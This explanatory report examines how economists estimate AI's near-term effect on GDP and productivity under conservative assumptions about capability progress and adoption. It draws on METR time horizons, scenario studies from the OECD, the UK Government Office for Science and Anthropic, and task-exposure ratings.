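# Estimating the near-term impact of AI under conservative assumptions about progress and adoption

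## What is estimated, and what makes an assumption conservative

Estimates of the near-term economic impact of artificial intelligence (AI) forecast how much more, or less, an economy will produce by a given year because people and firms use AI. Economists at banks, international organisations and universities have published such estimates steadily since early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the results differ greatly. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists fourteen. The lowest, by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, is 0.07 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. The highest, from GATE, a simulation model from the research group Epoch AI, is 30 points of output growth a year. Economists at the OECD estimate 0.25 to 0.6 points, and Goldman Sachs estimates 1.5.

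Some of this gap exists because the estimates measure different things. Acemoglu's figure is for US productivity, while GATE's is the total growth rate of world output. Subtracting the usual growth of 3 percent or so from GATE's figure leaves nearer 27 points of extra growth. AI Frontiers drew nine estimates on one chart in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*. To do this, it had to apply every growth rate to US output, whichever economy the rate came from, and assume 2 percent growth without AI wherever an author gave only the extra growth.

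Most of the gap between the estimates remains after they are put on one scale. Every estimate rests on a guess about capability and a guess about adoption. Capability is what AI systems can do, whether or not anyone uses them that way, and adoption (economists say "diffusion") is how far people and firms put them to use. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, call such predictions "unavoidably, joint forecasts" of the two. They polled economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and the general public, and tried to separate the two guesses by asking what would happen to the economy at a stated level of capability. Most of the experts' disagreement about the long run remained, because it came more from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than from different beliefs about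 how soon it would exist.

### Output and productivity

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital (such as machines, buildings and software) combined.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?* illustrates the distinction with three trench-digging firms. Alice's ten workers dig a mile a day by hand. Bob's two workers dig the same mile with an excavator, so his labour productivity is five times hers. But the excavator costs as much as eight workers, so his TFP, which takes that cost into account, equals Alice's. Carlos has the same inputs as Bob but digs a mile and a half a day. His TFP is higher because of better management, training or something else that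 is hard to count.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Handbook of Methods* ties the measures together:

growth in labour productivity = growth in TFP + capital's share of cost × growth in capital per unit of labour + labour's share of cost × growth in labour composition (roughly, the skill of the workforce)

The same scenario can produce different estimates for GDP and total factor productivity (TFP) because AI also affects investment. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a 2026 working paper from the AI company Anthropic by Korinek, Jones and colleagues, includes a "modest" scenario in which US GDP in 2030 is 1.6 percent higher than it would have been without AI, while TFP is only 0.7 percent higher. In that scenario, AI raises the return on capital, so firms invest more and the capital stock ends up 2.3 percent larger. Because capital earns 40 percent of income, this adds about 0.9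 percentage points to GDP. Comparing a TFP gain from one paper with a GDP gain from another can therefore suggest a twofold disagreement where none exists.

TFP is a more cautious measure of benefit than GDP. Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, points out that the additional investment behind part of a GDP gain comes out of consumption, so that part does not make people better off in the same way.

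### The no-AI path, and level against growth

Each of these gains is the difference between the economy with AI and the no-AI path, the course the economy would have taken without it. Nobody can observe this path, so forecasters have to assume one. Korinek and colleagues assume the no-AI economy grows 2 percent a year, with about 1.67 points coming from new ideas and 0.33 from a growing labour force. According to Karger and colleagues, baseline forecasts from government agencies and private forecasters typically put US growth at 2.0 percent in the medium run and 1.7 percent in the long run. Over ten years the difference between those two rates comes to 3 percent of GDP, more than the whole effect of AI in several of the lower estimates. Some official projections may already include a small gain from AI, and a forecaster who adds a full AI gain on top counts that part twice.

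Authors state the gap either as a level ("GDP will be 1.5 percent higher after ten years") or as a growth rate ("AI adds 0.15 points a year"). These can be the same claim, although the growth rate sounds less significant. Take an economy of 100 that grows at 2 percent a year without AI. After ten years it reaches 121.9. With AI, it grows at 2.15 percent a year and reaches 123.7, which is 1.5 percent more.

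A one-time gain in the level of output and a permanent gain in its growth rate have different effects after the tenth year. If AI raises the level once, growth returns to its old rate when adoption is complete, and the economy stays 1.5 percent larger than it would have been without AI. If AI raises the growth rate permanently, the gap keeps widening and passes 3 percent by year twenty. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, an estimate from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, projects almost entirely a gain in level, of 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075, with a lasting addition to growth of less than 0.04 points a year. A 2023 estimate by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek combines an 18 percent gain in level, spread over ten years, with a permanent one-point increase in annual growth. Cunningham lists it as 2.8 points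 a year, which is right for the first decade but far too high for the second.

### The horizon and the starting date

The most common horizon in this literature is ten years. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030, largely because their model covers only cognitive work and leaves out rapid advances in robotics, an omission that is harder to defend over longer horizons. The same is true of most cautious assumptions. For example, assuming that AI systems never improve beyond today's is a smaller mistake over four years than over ten.

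Some estimates cover a period with no fixed start date. Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points a year apply to the ten years after businesses have widely adopted generative AI, and its economists noted that past productivity booms began about twenty years after the breakthrough behind them. Reading the figure as a forecast for 2023 to 2033 places the gains too early, by an unknown number of years.

Spreading a ten-year estimate evenly over the decade overstates the effect through 2030, because adoption starts slowly. Arnon's 1.5 percent averages roughly 0.15 points a year, which would give 0.9 percent over the six years to the end of 2030. But he estimates yearly contributions of 0.01 points in 2025, 0.09 in 2027 and 0.18 in 2030, with a peak of about 0.2 in 2032. Interpolating linearly between these years gives a total of only about 0.6 percent by the end of 2030.

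An estimate of growth depends on its starting date as much as its end date. In the "extreme" scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the economy in 2030 is 49 percent larger than in 2024 and 40 percent larger than in mid-2026. It is also 32 percent larger than on the no-AI path, and only this difference is an effect of AI.

It also matters whether an estimate counts the gains that AI had already brought by 2026. In the Korinek model, the gain is the product of three inputs: the share of the economy's work made up of tasks AI affects, the share of instances of those tasks in which people use AI, and the gain per task, in logarithms. The model's values for mid-2026 are 0.14, 0.10 and 0.30, which multiply to 0.0042. The modest scenario's values for 2030 are 0.20, 0.20 and 0.30, which multiply to 0.012. So about a third of the 2030 gain was already in place by mid-2026. That third belongs in an estimate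 of AI's total effect but not in an estimate of what is still to come. Adding the full 2030 gain to actual 2026 GDP counts that third twice, because it is already part of that GDP.

### Four combinations of progress and adoption

Capability and adoption can each move slowly or quickly, which gives four broad futures. The Korinek inputs give a rough TFP gain for each, if their modest values stand for "slow" and their extreme values for "fast". The gain is approximately labour's 60 percent share of income multiplied by all three inputs.

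| TFP in 2030, percent above the no-AI path | Slow adoption (people use AI for 20 percent of the instances it affects) | Fast adoption (60 percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress (AI affects 20 percent of work; gain per task 0.30) | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Fast progress (AI affects 50 percent of work; gain per task 0.80) | 4.8 | 14.4 |

Korinek and colleagues ran their full model only for the slow–slow and fast–fast cases, where it gives 0.7 and 13.4 percent. The figures for the mixed cases are rough estimates from simple arithmetic on the same inputs.

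Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects fast progress with slow adoption. In NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026), he predicts that AI will get "really, really good" but will enter the economy more slowly. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) sorts commentators on jobs into camps, two of which match other combinations of progress and adoption. The "alarmed" expect capability to keep jumping and employers to adopt it with little friction. The "patient" expect the technology to hit limits, and expect unreliable output and the work of reorganising firms to slow the adoption of whatever does arrive. Slow progress with fast adoption gets less attention, though it is easy to picture the models stalling while businesses spend the rest of the decade catching up with them.

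In this table, fast progress with slow adoption yields more than twice as much as slow progress with fast adoption. That result follows from the ranges chosen for the inputs, and a wider range for adoption could reverse the order. Whatever the ranges, the inputs multiply, so an observer cannot tell from national output data alone which of them is limiting the gain. The difference still affects how soon further gains can come. If capability is far ahead of use, firms could gain quickly once some obstacle is removed, but if use has caught up, further gains have to wait for better systems.

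Assumptions about progress and adoption are not independent, because cheaper and more reliable systems are easier to adopt. A forecaster who assumes fast progress but slow adoption should give a reason, such as regulation or the time it takes to redesign work around a new tool.

### Two meanings of "conservative"

Economists who call an estimate of AI's benefits conservative usually mean that they chose assumptions that make it more likely to be too low than too high. A finance ministry wants this kind of caution because a government that spends expected savings in advance is in trouble if they don't materialize. Arnon, for example, mentions as a very preliminary result that AI could reduce US federal deficits by $400 billion between 2026 and 2035.

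Someone planning for harm, such as the manager of an unemployment insurance fund, needs assumptions that do not understate the hazard, so assuming slow progress and slow adoption is reckless. In the Korinek scenarios, unemployment in 2030 is 3.9 percent under modest change, barely above its normal 3.8, and 11.9 percent under extreme change. A fund built for the first would be far too small for the second. Tawil argues on these grounds for starting now on measures that make sense across the scenarios, such as better data collection and trials of wage insurance and training. The same low figure for AI progress can therefore be prudent in a budget but negligent in a safety plan. "Conservative" means unlikely to overstate when the subject is GDP or productivity, but estimates of harm need an explicit statement of which error they are meant to avoid.

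Calling an estimate "conservative" tells a reader little on its own, because authors use the word for estimates across the whole range. Writers at MIT Sloan called McKinsey's projection of $17.1 to $25.6 trillion a year "relatively conservative", and then called Acemoglu's far smaller one "more conservative". *GATE* (2025) warns that leaving out AI's effect on research in general might make its estimate "excessively conservative", though it also lists omissions that would have the opposite effect. A reader needs to know which inputs the author set low, and compared with what. Korinek and colleagues explain this for the 0.14 they use as the affected share in mid-2026. They call it conservative because it counts AI assistance at half weight, assigns zero to rarely used tasks and relies on data from late 2025.

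### Conservative estimates, central forecasts and lower bounds

A central forecast is what someone expects after weighing every possibility. The median respondent in each group that Karger and colleagues polled expected US growth of 2.5 percent a year by 2030, which already allows for some chance of very rapid AI progress. When asked to assume rapid progress, the experts gave a conditional forecast of around 4 percent. A scenario describes what could happen without predicting that it will, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to theirs. A model's output can also differ from what its maker expects. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) advises against treating its results as precise quantitative predictions, and Ege Erdil, its lead author, said that he does not personally predict 30 percent growth over the next ten years.

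A conservative estimate is deliberately lower than the central forecast, but it can easily end up lower than the forecaster intended. Setting each of the three inputs to half its most likely value may seem only moderately cautious each time, but it reduces their product to an eighth of what the most likely values would give.

Even so, the true effect could be smaller than a conservative estimate. Acemoglu's estimate is the one most often misread. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026) describes it as "deliberately conservative", but Acemoglu presents it as an upper bound. In the published version, he estimates that AI will raise TFP by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years, slightly less than in the draft that Cunningham's 0.07 is based on. Both descriptions can be right, because the figure is a ceiling given his inputs, which he suspects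 are too generous, but is low compared with estimates that include effects he leaves out, such as AI speeding up science.

A true lower bound would have to hold even in the worst case, and zero is too high to be one because AI's effect could be negative. Firms that reorganise around a new technology often spend time and money before they see measurable returns, so recorded productivity can fall at first. Acemoglu also gives a deliberately speculative case in which AI appears to raise GDP by 2 percent but lowers welfare by 0.72 percent, because some of the new activity is manipulation and defence against attacks. All fourteen forecasts on Cunningham's list are positive, so none is a lower bound in this sense.

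## Choosing an assumption about AI progress

An estimate for 2030 requires an assumption about how capable AI systems will be by then, because capability largely determines the share of work that AI affects and the gain per task. A forecaster can assume, from most to least cautious, that capability stays at its current level, rises more slowly than it has recently, or keeps rising at its recent rate.

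### Task length as a yardstick

A common measure of progress is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced in 2025. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long a human expert would take to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and records how long they take. It then has each AI agent try every task six times and fits a curve relating the agent's success to human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

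An AI with a two-hour horizon may not be able to do every job that takes a person two hours, because METR's tasks are mostly software problems with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. The human testers start without background knowledge, so their times resemble a new contractor's more than an experienced employee's. Success near the horizon also varies from task to task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It succeeded every time on a third of the tasks of roughly that length, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

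Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), who introduced the measure, reported a horizon of around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) reports that it had reached 12 hours by February 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months.

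Time horizons are measured less reliably as they get longer. METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable on the task set it used until the November update. Only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours in that set had measured human times, and the rest had estimates (METR, 2026). Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early growth in horizons came from crossing this easier range, but the growth in 2026 did not.

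### Frozen capability

Under frozen capability, the AI systems of 2030 are no better than the best ones available at a stated date. This would be accurate as a forecast only if several sources of improvement failed together. Larger training runs would have to stop producing better models, or companies would have to become unable to build them. Training on problems with checkable answers would have to bring no benefit outside mathematics and code. Researchers would have to go years without an idea as useful as the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. A collapse in investment could cause much of this by itself. In the OECD working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) consider such a plateau plausible and compare it to the speed of passenger aircraft, which stopped rising around 1960. But they think some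 useful advances in algorithms are likely before 2030.

Freezing capability makes more sense as an accounting choice. The forecaster counts only what existing systems can do, which anyone can test. If the affected share stays at its mid-2026 value of 0.14 while adoption doubles to 20 percent, the inputs of Korinek and colleagues give a TFP gain of about 0.5 percent in 2030. Their modest scenario gives 0.7 percent because the affected share grows to 0.20.

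An AI model can become more useful even if the model itself doesn't change. The Government Office for Science expects gains from new ways of integrating AI into products even if progress slows significantly. Much of an AI agent's usefulness depends on the software around the model, which gives it tools and manages its steps. OpenAI improved this software for its coding agent when it launched a new model in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model and improved software together made the agent 1.9 times faster on a web-browsing benchmark, but it does not separate their effects.

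Lower prices also increase AI's economic impact, because automating a task at a high cost adds little to output. Erdil (2025) shows in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that Acemoglu's estimate counts only 23 percent of the tasks exposed to AI as worth automating. If cheaper AI doubled that percentage, the estimate would also double, even if the models became no more capable.

The cost of a given level of performance tends to fall. Hobbs and colleagues cite research showing that the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed standard halved roughly every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, it would fall 64-fold in four years. Prices for users fall less steadily. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on coding tasks at less than half the cost per task. But its price per token (the unit of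 text AI companies charge for) was 2.5 times that of OpenAI's previous model, and it did no better than that model on a broader set of tests.

A forecaster who assumes AI capability stays fixed should therefore still let the gain per task and the share of tasks worth automating rise somewhat by 2030. Holding those fixed too is a further cautious assumption, which the forecaster should state alongside the estimate.

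### Slowed progress

Slowed progress requires only that the sources of improvement weaken. For example, bigger models and more training might still help, but by less than developers hoped, so investors would put in less money and the next models would grow less. According to Hobbs and colleagues, each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has used about a hundred times the computing power of the one before, which makes progress sensitive to any loss of investor confidence. Shortages of chips, electricity or good data would also slow progress, as would disappointing adoption, since customers' spending has to justify the investment.

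Published growth rates allow a rough estimate of how much AI progress would slow if computing power ("compute") grew more slowly. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a study commissioned by Google DeepMind, estimates that the compute used to train leading models grows by a factor of 4 to 5 each year. Better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance every eight months, which multiplies the effect of training compute by about 2.8 a year. Together, they raise "effective compute" almost 13-fold a year. The calculation assumes that each doubling of effective compute brings an equal step in capability.

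Epoch AI expects the total stock of leading AI chips to grow 2.3-fold a year. If growth in training compute slowed to that rate, effective compute would grow 6.5-fold a year, and each step in capability would take about 36 percent longer. This assumes that algorithms keep improving at the old rate, but Epoch AI cites some evidence that algorithmic progress depends on growing compute. If algorithmic progress slowed in the same proportion, each step would take about 80 percent longer.

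Chip supply alone need not cause this slowdown soon. Epoch AI estimates that a single leading training run uses about 2.5 percent of installed capacity. At the rates above, that share would roughly double every year and take more than three years to reach 25 percent. Training models to reason may hit limits sooner. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated that the horizon was growing tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by rewarding correct answers) took up a sizable fraction of compute. By November 2026, METR's results had not shown this slowdown.

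### Continuation of the trend

For the trend to continue to 2030, spending must keep growing at a rate few industries have sustained. Epoch AI calculates that the largest models of 2030 would need about 1,000 times the compute of the leading models at the time of its study. The chips and buildings needed to train one of these models would cost around $200 billion and draw gigawatts of electricity. Human-written text might run short, so developers would need more images, video and machine-generated training data. AI companies' revenue, which had been tripling each year, would have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch AI finds no single compelling reason why any of this should fail before 2030. It considers the most credible threats to be a change in investors' mood, tight regulation and shortages of chips or power.

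The forecaster also has to decide which trend to continue. The table shows METR's time horizon projected from one 40-hour work week in November 2026 to the end of 2030, counting 2,000 working hours as a year. For slowing progress, it uses Hobbs and colleagues' rule that each doubling takes 30 percent longer than the last.

| Assumption | Time horizon at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| Frozen capability | 1 working week |
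| Slowed progress, from a 7-month doubling | about 3 months |
| Slowed progress, from a 3.6-month doubling | about 10 months |
| Continued 7-month doubling | about 2.5 years |
| Continued 3.6-month doubling | about 250 years |

The last figure is far outside the range in which anyone has tested the measure, and few single tasks take 250 years of one person's work. Economic effects also do not grow in proportion to the horizon, because the affected share cannot exceed 100 percent. The table is more useful for showing how much progress a cautious forecast leaves out. Even continuing the older seven-month trend assumes progress at about half the current rate.

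Part of the recent speed may come from AI itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR thought that AI had probably caused much of the acceleration but cited no decisive evidence (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). Outsiders cannot easily check this, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A conservative estimate can leave out any further acceleration from AI, but it should not assume by default that progress will slow when the latest evidence suggests it has sped up.

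### Three definitions of slow progress

Forecasters who want a ready-made cautious scenario can choose among several, and they differ in how much progress "slow" allows.

Hobbs and colleagues define two scenarios for the OECD. In "progress stalls", the best systems of mid-2030 closely resemble those of 2025, with better products built on them. Time horizons double once from their 2025 level and then stop growing, reaching 4 hours for software tasks, 3 hours for mathematics and 3 minutes for using a computer to reach a goal. In "progress slows", the horizons reach 2 days for software, 17 days for mathematics and 3 hours for computer use. AI does structured reasoning at a researcher's level, but people still have to define its tasks and review important decisions. Robots mostly stay in controlled settings such as warehouses. Starting from a seven-month doubling time, the 30 percent rule gives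 about four doublings between late 2025 and mid-2030, compared with eight under the old trend. That is close to the pace in the calculation above when algorithms slow along with compute.

The Government Office for Science also has two slow-progress scenarios, but they share one level of capability, with AI outperforming humans at a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030. They differ mostly in adoption. In "Slow Burn", limited adoption brings minimal economic benefit. In "Open Frontier", significant adoption brings a modest benefit and considerable loss of jobs, and many harms are hard to contain with security measures. The scenarios avoid milestones for particular models because these could soon become outdated, but this makes the scenarios hard to turn into numbers.

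Karger and colleagues gave their survey respondents the most concrete definition of slow progress. In their "slow" scenario for the end of 2030, AI can write a literature review as well as a capable PhD student but rarely finds new and workable solutions to difficult problems. It can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. It can resolve most customer complaints, book a week's holiday, and match a competent assistant on well-defined errands of up to an hour. It writes respectable short stories, but its novels need heavy rewriting. Household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help, and no car can drive itself everywhere.

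The survey counts a capability only if the computing costs no more than a suitable human professional's 2025 pay for the same amount of time, and the AI is usually at least as reliable as the people who do the work for a living. A capability can count even if nobody uses AI for the task. This rule suits economic estimates because it excludes demonstrations that cost too much or fail too often to save anyone money.

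| Level expected for 2030 | Scenario | Models of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Software tasks of 4 hours | OECD stalls | Passed by February 2026 |
| Some university mathematics, trouble with novel problems | OECD stalls | Passed |
| Computer-use tasks of 3 minutes | OECD stalls | Very probably passed |
| Software tasks of 2 days | OECD slows | Reached, or nearly |
| Researcher-level reasoning in mathematics | OECD slows | Reached |
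| Computer-use tasks of 3 hours | OECD slows | Unclear |
| People define tasks and review decisions | OECD slows | Still accurate |
| Half of 8-hour freelance software jobs | Survey slow | Probably passed |
| Few new solutions to difficult problems | Survey slow | Out of date in mathematics |
| Hour-long errands at an assistant's standard | Survey slow | Reliability unproven |
| AI better than humans at a minority of cognitive tasks | UK, both | Still plausible |

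The software results are the clearest. The OECD paper came out in February 2026 with evidence up to October 2025, and the 12-hour horizon from February 2026 was already three times the paper's "stalls" figure for 2030. A working week is also longer than two working days, though slightly shorter than two 24-hour days, and the paper does not make clear which kind of day it means.

METR's tasks resemble freelance jobs, and a model that completes half of week-long tasks should complete well over half of eight-hour ones. *GPT-6 Astra* (Latent.Space, 2026) puts the model's engineering work at under $6 an hour, so cost is no obstacle either. The remaining doubt about the survey's software item is whether clients' instructions are as clear as METR's.

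OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult math problems, and had already helped solve long-standing open math problems. These results go beyond "stalls" and contradict the survey's description of an assistant that rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems.

The evidence on computer use is less clear. OpenAI reports a score of 72.6 percent on the OSWorld 2.0 benchmark, with the model spending roughly 40 minutes on each task. Since AI agents usually work faster than people, these tasks would probably take a person longer than three minutes, but the model's 40 minutes cannot be compared directly with the OECD's three hours of human time. Failing more than a quarter of tasks would be unacceptable in a human assistant, so the survey's reliability rule may still exclude this item.

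None of these results bears on driving, household robots, novels or customer complaints, so those parts of the scenarios need separate evidence.

The statements about judgment have remained the most accurate. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's new tests. In one, models designed AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual work tasks at Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for its employees.

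The "progress stalls" scenario assumes models weaker than those already on sale, so it no longer describes a slow future for digital work. "Progress slows" and the survey's "slow" scenario are still usable for reliability and judgment, but current models already match or exceed the software and mathematics capabilities they describe.

### Reasons to expect more, and reasons to expect limits

Erdil, the GATE model's lead author, argues that even a generous extrapolation from present abilities will usually be too low. Extrapolation works only for tasks that AI already does at some minimal level, and he expects most of the future economic gains to come from tasks that AI cannot yet do at all.

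Erdil's evidence is a series of past mistakes about what AI could do. In 2013 an influential economics paper by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that computers could automate only what programmers could spell out in rules, a restriction that deep learning then removed. Economists later described AI as a machine for making predictions, shortly before it began to write text and code. The computer scientist Andrew Ng's 2016 table of important AI capabilities included neither programming nor mathematics. Erdil considers Acemoglu's figure reasonable for a technology that only improves on existing language models, but not for AI ten years on.

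He proposes starting from the human brain, which proves that a system with its resources can do any task people do. Developers already match his estimates of the brain's computing power and, on most tasks, its training data, so they lack only an equally good learning algorithm. He assumes that the compute needed to discover one is equally likely to be any order of magnitude between what the field has used so far and a theoretical ceiling, a span of 15 to 19 orders. The field might cover three of these by 2030, which gives about a 20 percent chance of discovering the algorithm by then, and he halves this to allow for doubts about the model. The result depends heavily on the assumption that every order is equally likely, for which there is little evidence. His historical point is stronger, and the growth of the time horizon from 50 minutes to a week since he wrote supports it. But he makes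 it about forecasts more than a few years ahead, so it counts less against a frozen assumption for 2030 than against one for 2035.

The case for limits rests on the difference between work a computer can and cannot check. Reinforcement learning has driven recent gains in code and mathematics, where a program can verify each answer. This method is harder to apply to choosing a research direction or judging a business plan, where success is vague or takes months to show. Hobbs and colleagues report that gains from this training appear to carry over to other work less well than gains from training larger models.

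*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark trends with data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI. At 80 percent reliability, the horizon that benchmark scores imply is 33 times what OpenAI measured on its internal work, and 41 times what Google measured. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts. The exact ratios deserve caution because the benchmark figures are extrapolated and research at an AI company is harder than most office work. Still, both companies' data show shorter horizons in real work than benchmarks imply, and an economic estimate depends on performance in real work.

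Both arguments can be correct, because AI could gain abilities that nobody listed in advance and still be unreliable at loosely defined work. For a conservative estimate of benefits to 2030, the most defensible main assumption is that progress slows, starting from the models of late 2026. The estimate should also include frozen capability as a lower case and a continuation of the trend as a comparison.

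### Dating the assumption

Every assumption about AI capability describes AI at a particular date, which is often much earlier than the publication date. Acemoglu's paper appeared in 2024, but its measure of which tasks language models could affect comes from a 2023 study. Even in March 2024, the time horizon was only about 4 minutes, according to the Government Office for Science. Anyone who reuses Acemoglu's measure for 2030 is assuming seven years without progress, and progress in the first three has already proved that assumption wrong. The questionnaire by Karger and colleagues is also out of date. They marked "a few hours" as the correct answer to how long a software task AI could complete, but by November 2026 the correct answer was "a few days".

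A workable rule is to date an estimate by the newest models behind its oldest capability input, and to name those models. An estimate that combines a 2023 rating of tasks with a 2026 measurement of time savings still relies on 2023 capabilities for the share of tasks affected. Naming a model also lets later readers measure how far capabilities have advanced since. For example, Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Before using an older scenario, a forecaster should compare its end point with current models, as in the table above, and restart the projection from the present wherever current models have already passed that point. At a 3.6-month doubling time, a capability assumption that is one year old describes models with a tenth of the current time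 horizon.

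## Measuring how much work AI can do and how much it saves

Economic estimates represent AI capability with two quantities, the affected share and the gain per task. The affected share is the share of tasks that AI affects, weighted by pay, and the gain per task is the fall in the logarithm of a task's cost. Published values for the affected share range from about 0.14 to 0.5. Those for the gain per task range from below zero to more than 2, so an estimate depends heavily on which evidence is used.

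### Rating what AI could speed up

Acemoglu, Anthropic, and Korinek and colleagues all draw on ratings that Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) published in *GPTs are GPTs*. The ratings start from O*NET, a US government database that breaks 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. For each task, or for the more general activities that make it up, a rater judged whether a language model would let a person finish in half the time or less. The quality had to stay the same, meaning that whoever received the work would not notice or care that AI had helped. A task got the label E1 if a chatbot alone would be enough, E2 if someone would first have to build extra software around the model, and E0 otherwise. People familiar with language models produced one set of ratings, and GPT-4 produced another.

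| Tasks counted as affected | Share of tasks, human raters | Share of tasks, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| E1 only | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| E1, plus E2 at half weight | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| E1 and E2 in full | 0.47 | 0.56 |

The weight of E2 tasks changes the answer threefold, far more than the choice of rater does. Eloundou and colleagues mostly give these tasks half weight, because building the extra software they need takes further investment. Most of that software did not exist in early 2023, but AI agents that can search, run code and edit files now provide much of it, so the first row understates what current systems can do.

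The totals are more trustworthy than the ratings of individual tasks. Humans and GPT-4 agreed 81 percent of the time on whether a task was E1. But both gave that label to only about one task in seven, so they would have agreed about 75 percent of the time by chance. The correlation between their E1 ratings was only 0.22.

Some of the disagreement comes from the method. The human raters knew language models better than they knew the jobs, and often could not see which occupation an activity belonged to. "Execute sales or other financial transactions" describes the work of both an online merchant and a casino cashier, but only the merchant can do it entirely on a computer. The averages also give badly paid and well-paid tasks equal weight. Since better-paid occupations tend to have higher ratings, weighting by pay would probably raise the share.

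### From possible to profitable

Firms will not automate a task if a person can do it more cheaply. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) estimated how often this is true for computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. They used O*NET to identify 414 tasks in US businesses that consist of looking at something, such as checking that a tray holds the right items. They surveyed people who knew these jobs about how accurate a worker has to be, and calculated the cost of a system with the same accuracy, including engineering, data, training and five years of running costs. They counted a task as worth automating if the system would cost less than the wages it would save. These tasks accounted for 23 percent of the wages paid for vision tasks.

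The paper's example is a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 and spending about 6 percent of the job checking ingredients. A camera that spots spoiled food would save about $14,000 a year. Five years of those savings, at the paper's 5 percent discount rate, are worth roughly $65,000 today and have to cover developing, training and maintaining the system. Unlike a single bakery, a large chain could spread the development cost over many shops.

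The 23 percent that Acemoglu applies to AI in general comes from this study, and it fits language models poorly. The bakery has to pay for its own vision system, whereas the developer of a language model pays for training once and sells access to millions of customers. Svanberg and colleagues say that selling AI as a service would speed up automation. They also consider only systems good enough to replace the person at the task, not weaker ones that help the person do it. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, drops this restriction and lets firms choose how much of a task to automate.

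Some evidence supports keeping the figure low. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy quotes Neil Thompson, who co-wrote the vision study, as saying that even if costs fell by 20 percent a year, it would take decades for vision tasks to become worth automating. That matters for work that needs custom equipment. For office work on a computer, 23 percent is a very cautious assumption, and a forecaster who uses it should say that it comes from a study of a different technology.

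### What people already use AI for

Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) measures exposure from records of how people use Claude. A task counts as covered if Eloundou and colleagues rated it as feasible and it appears often enough in work-related use. A covered task gets full weight where Claude does it outright and half weight where Claude assists a person. Massenkoff and McCrory average these weights across each occupation's tasks, in proportion to the time workers spend on them. Korinek and colleagues report exposure of 0.22 for cognitive occupations, 0.01 for all others and 0.14 overall.

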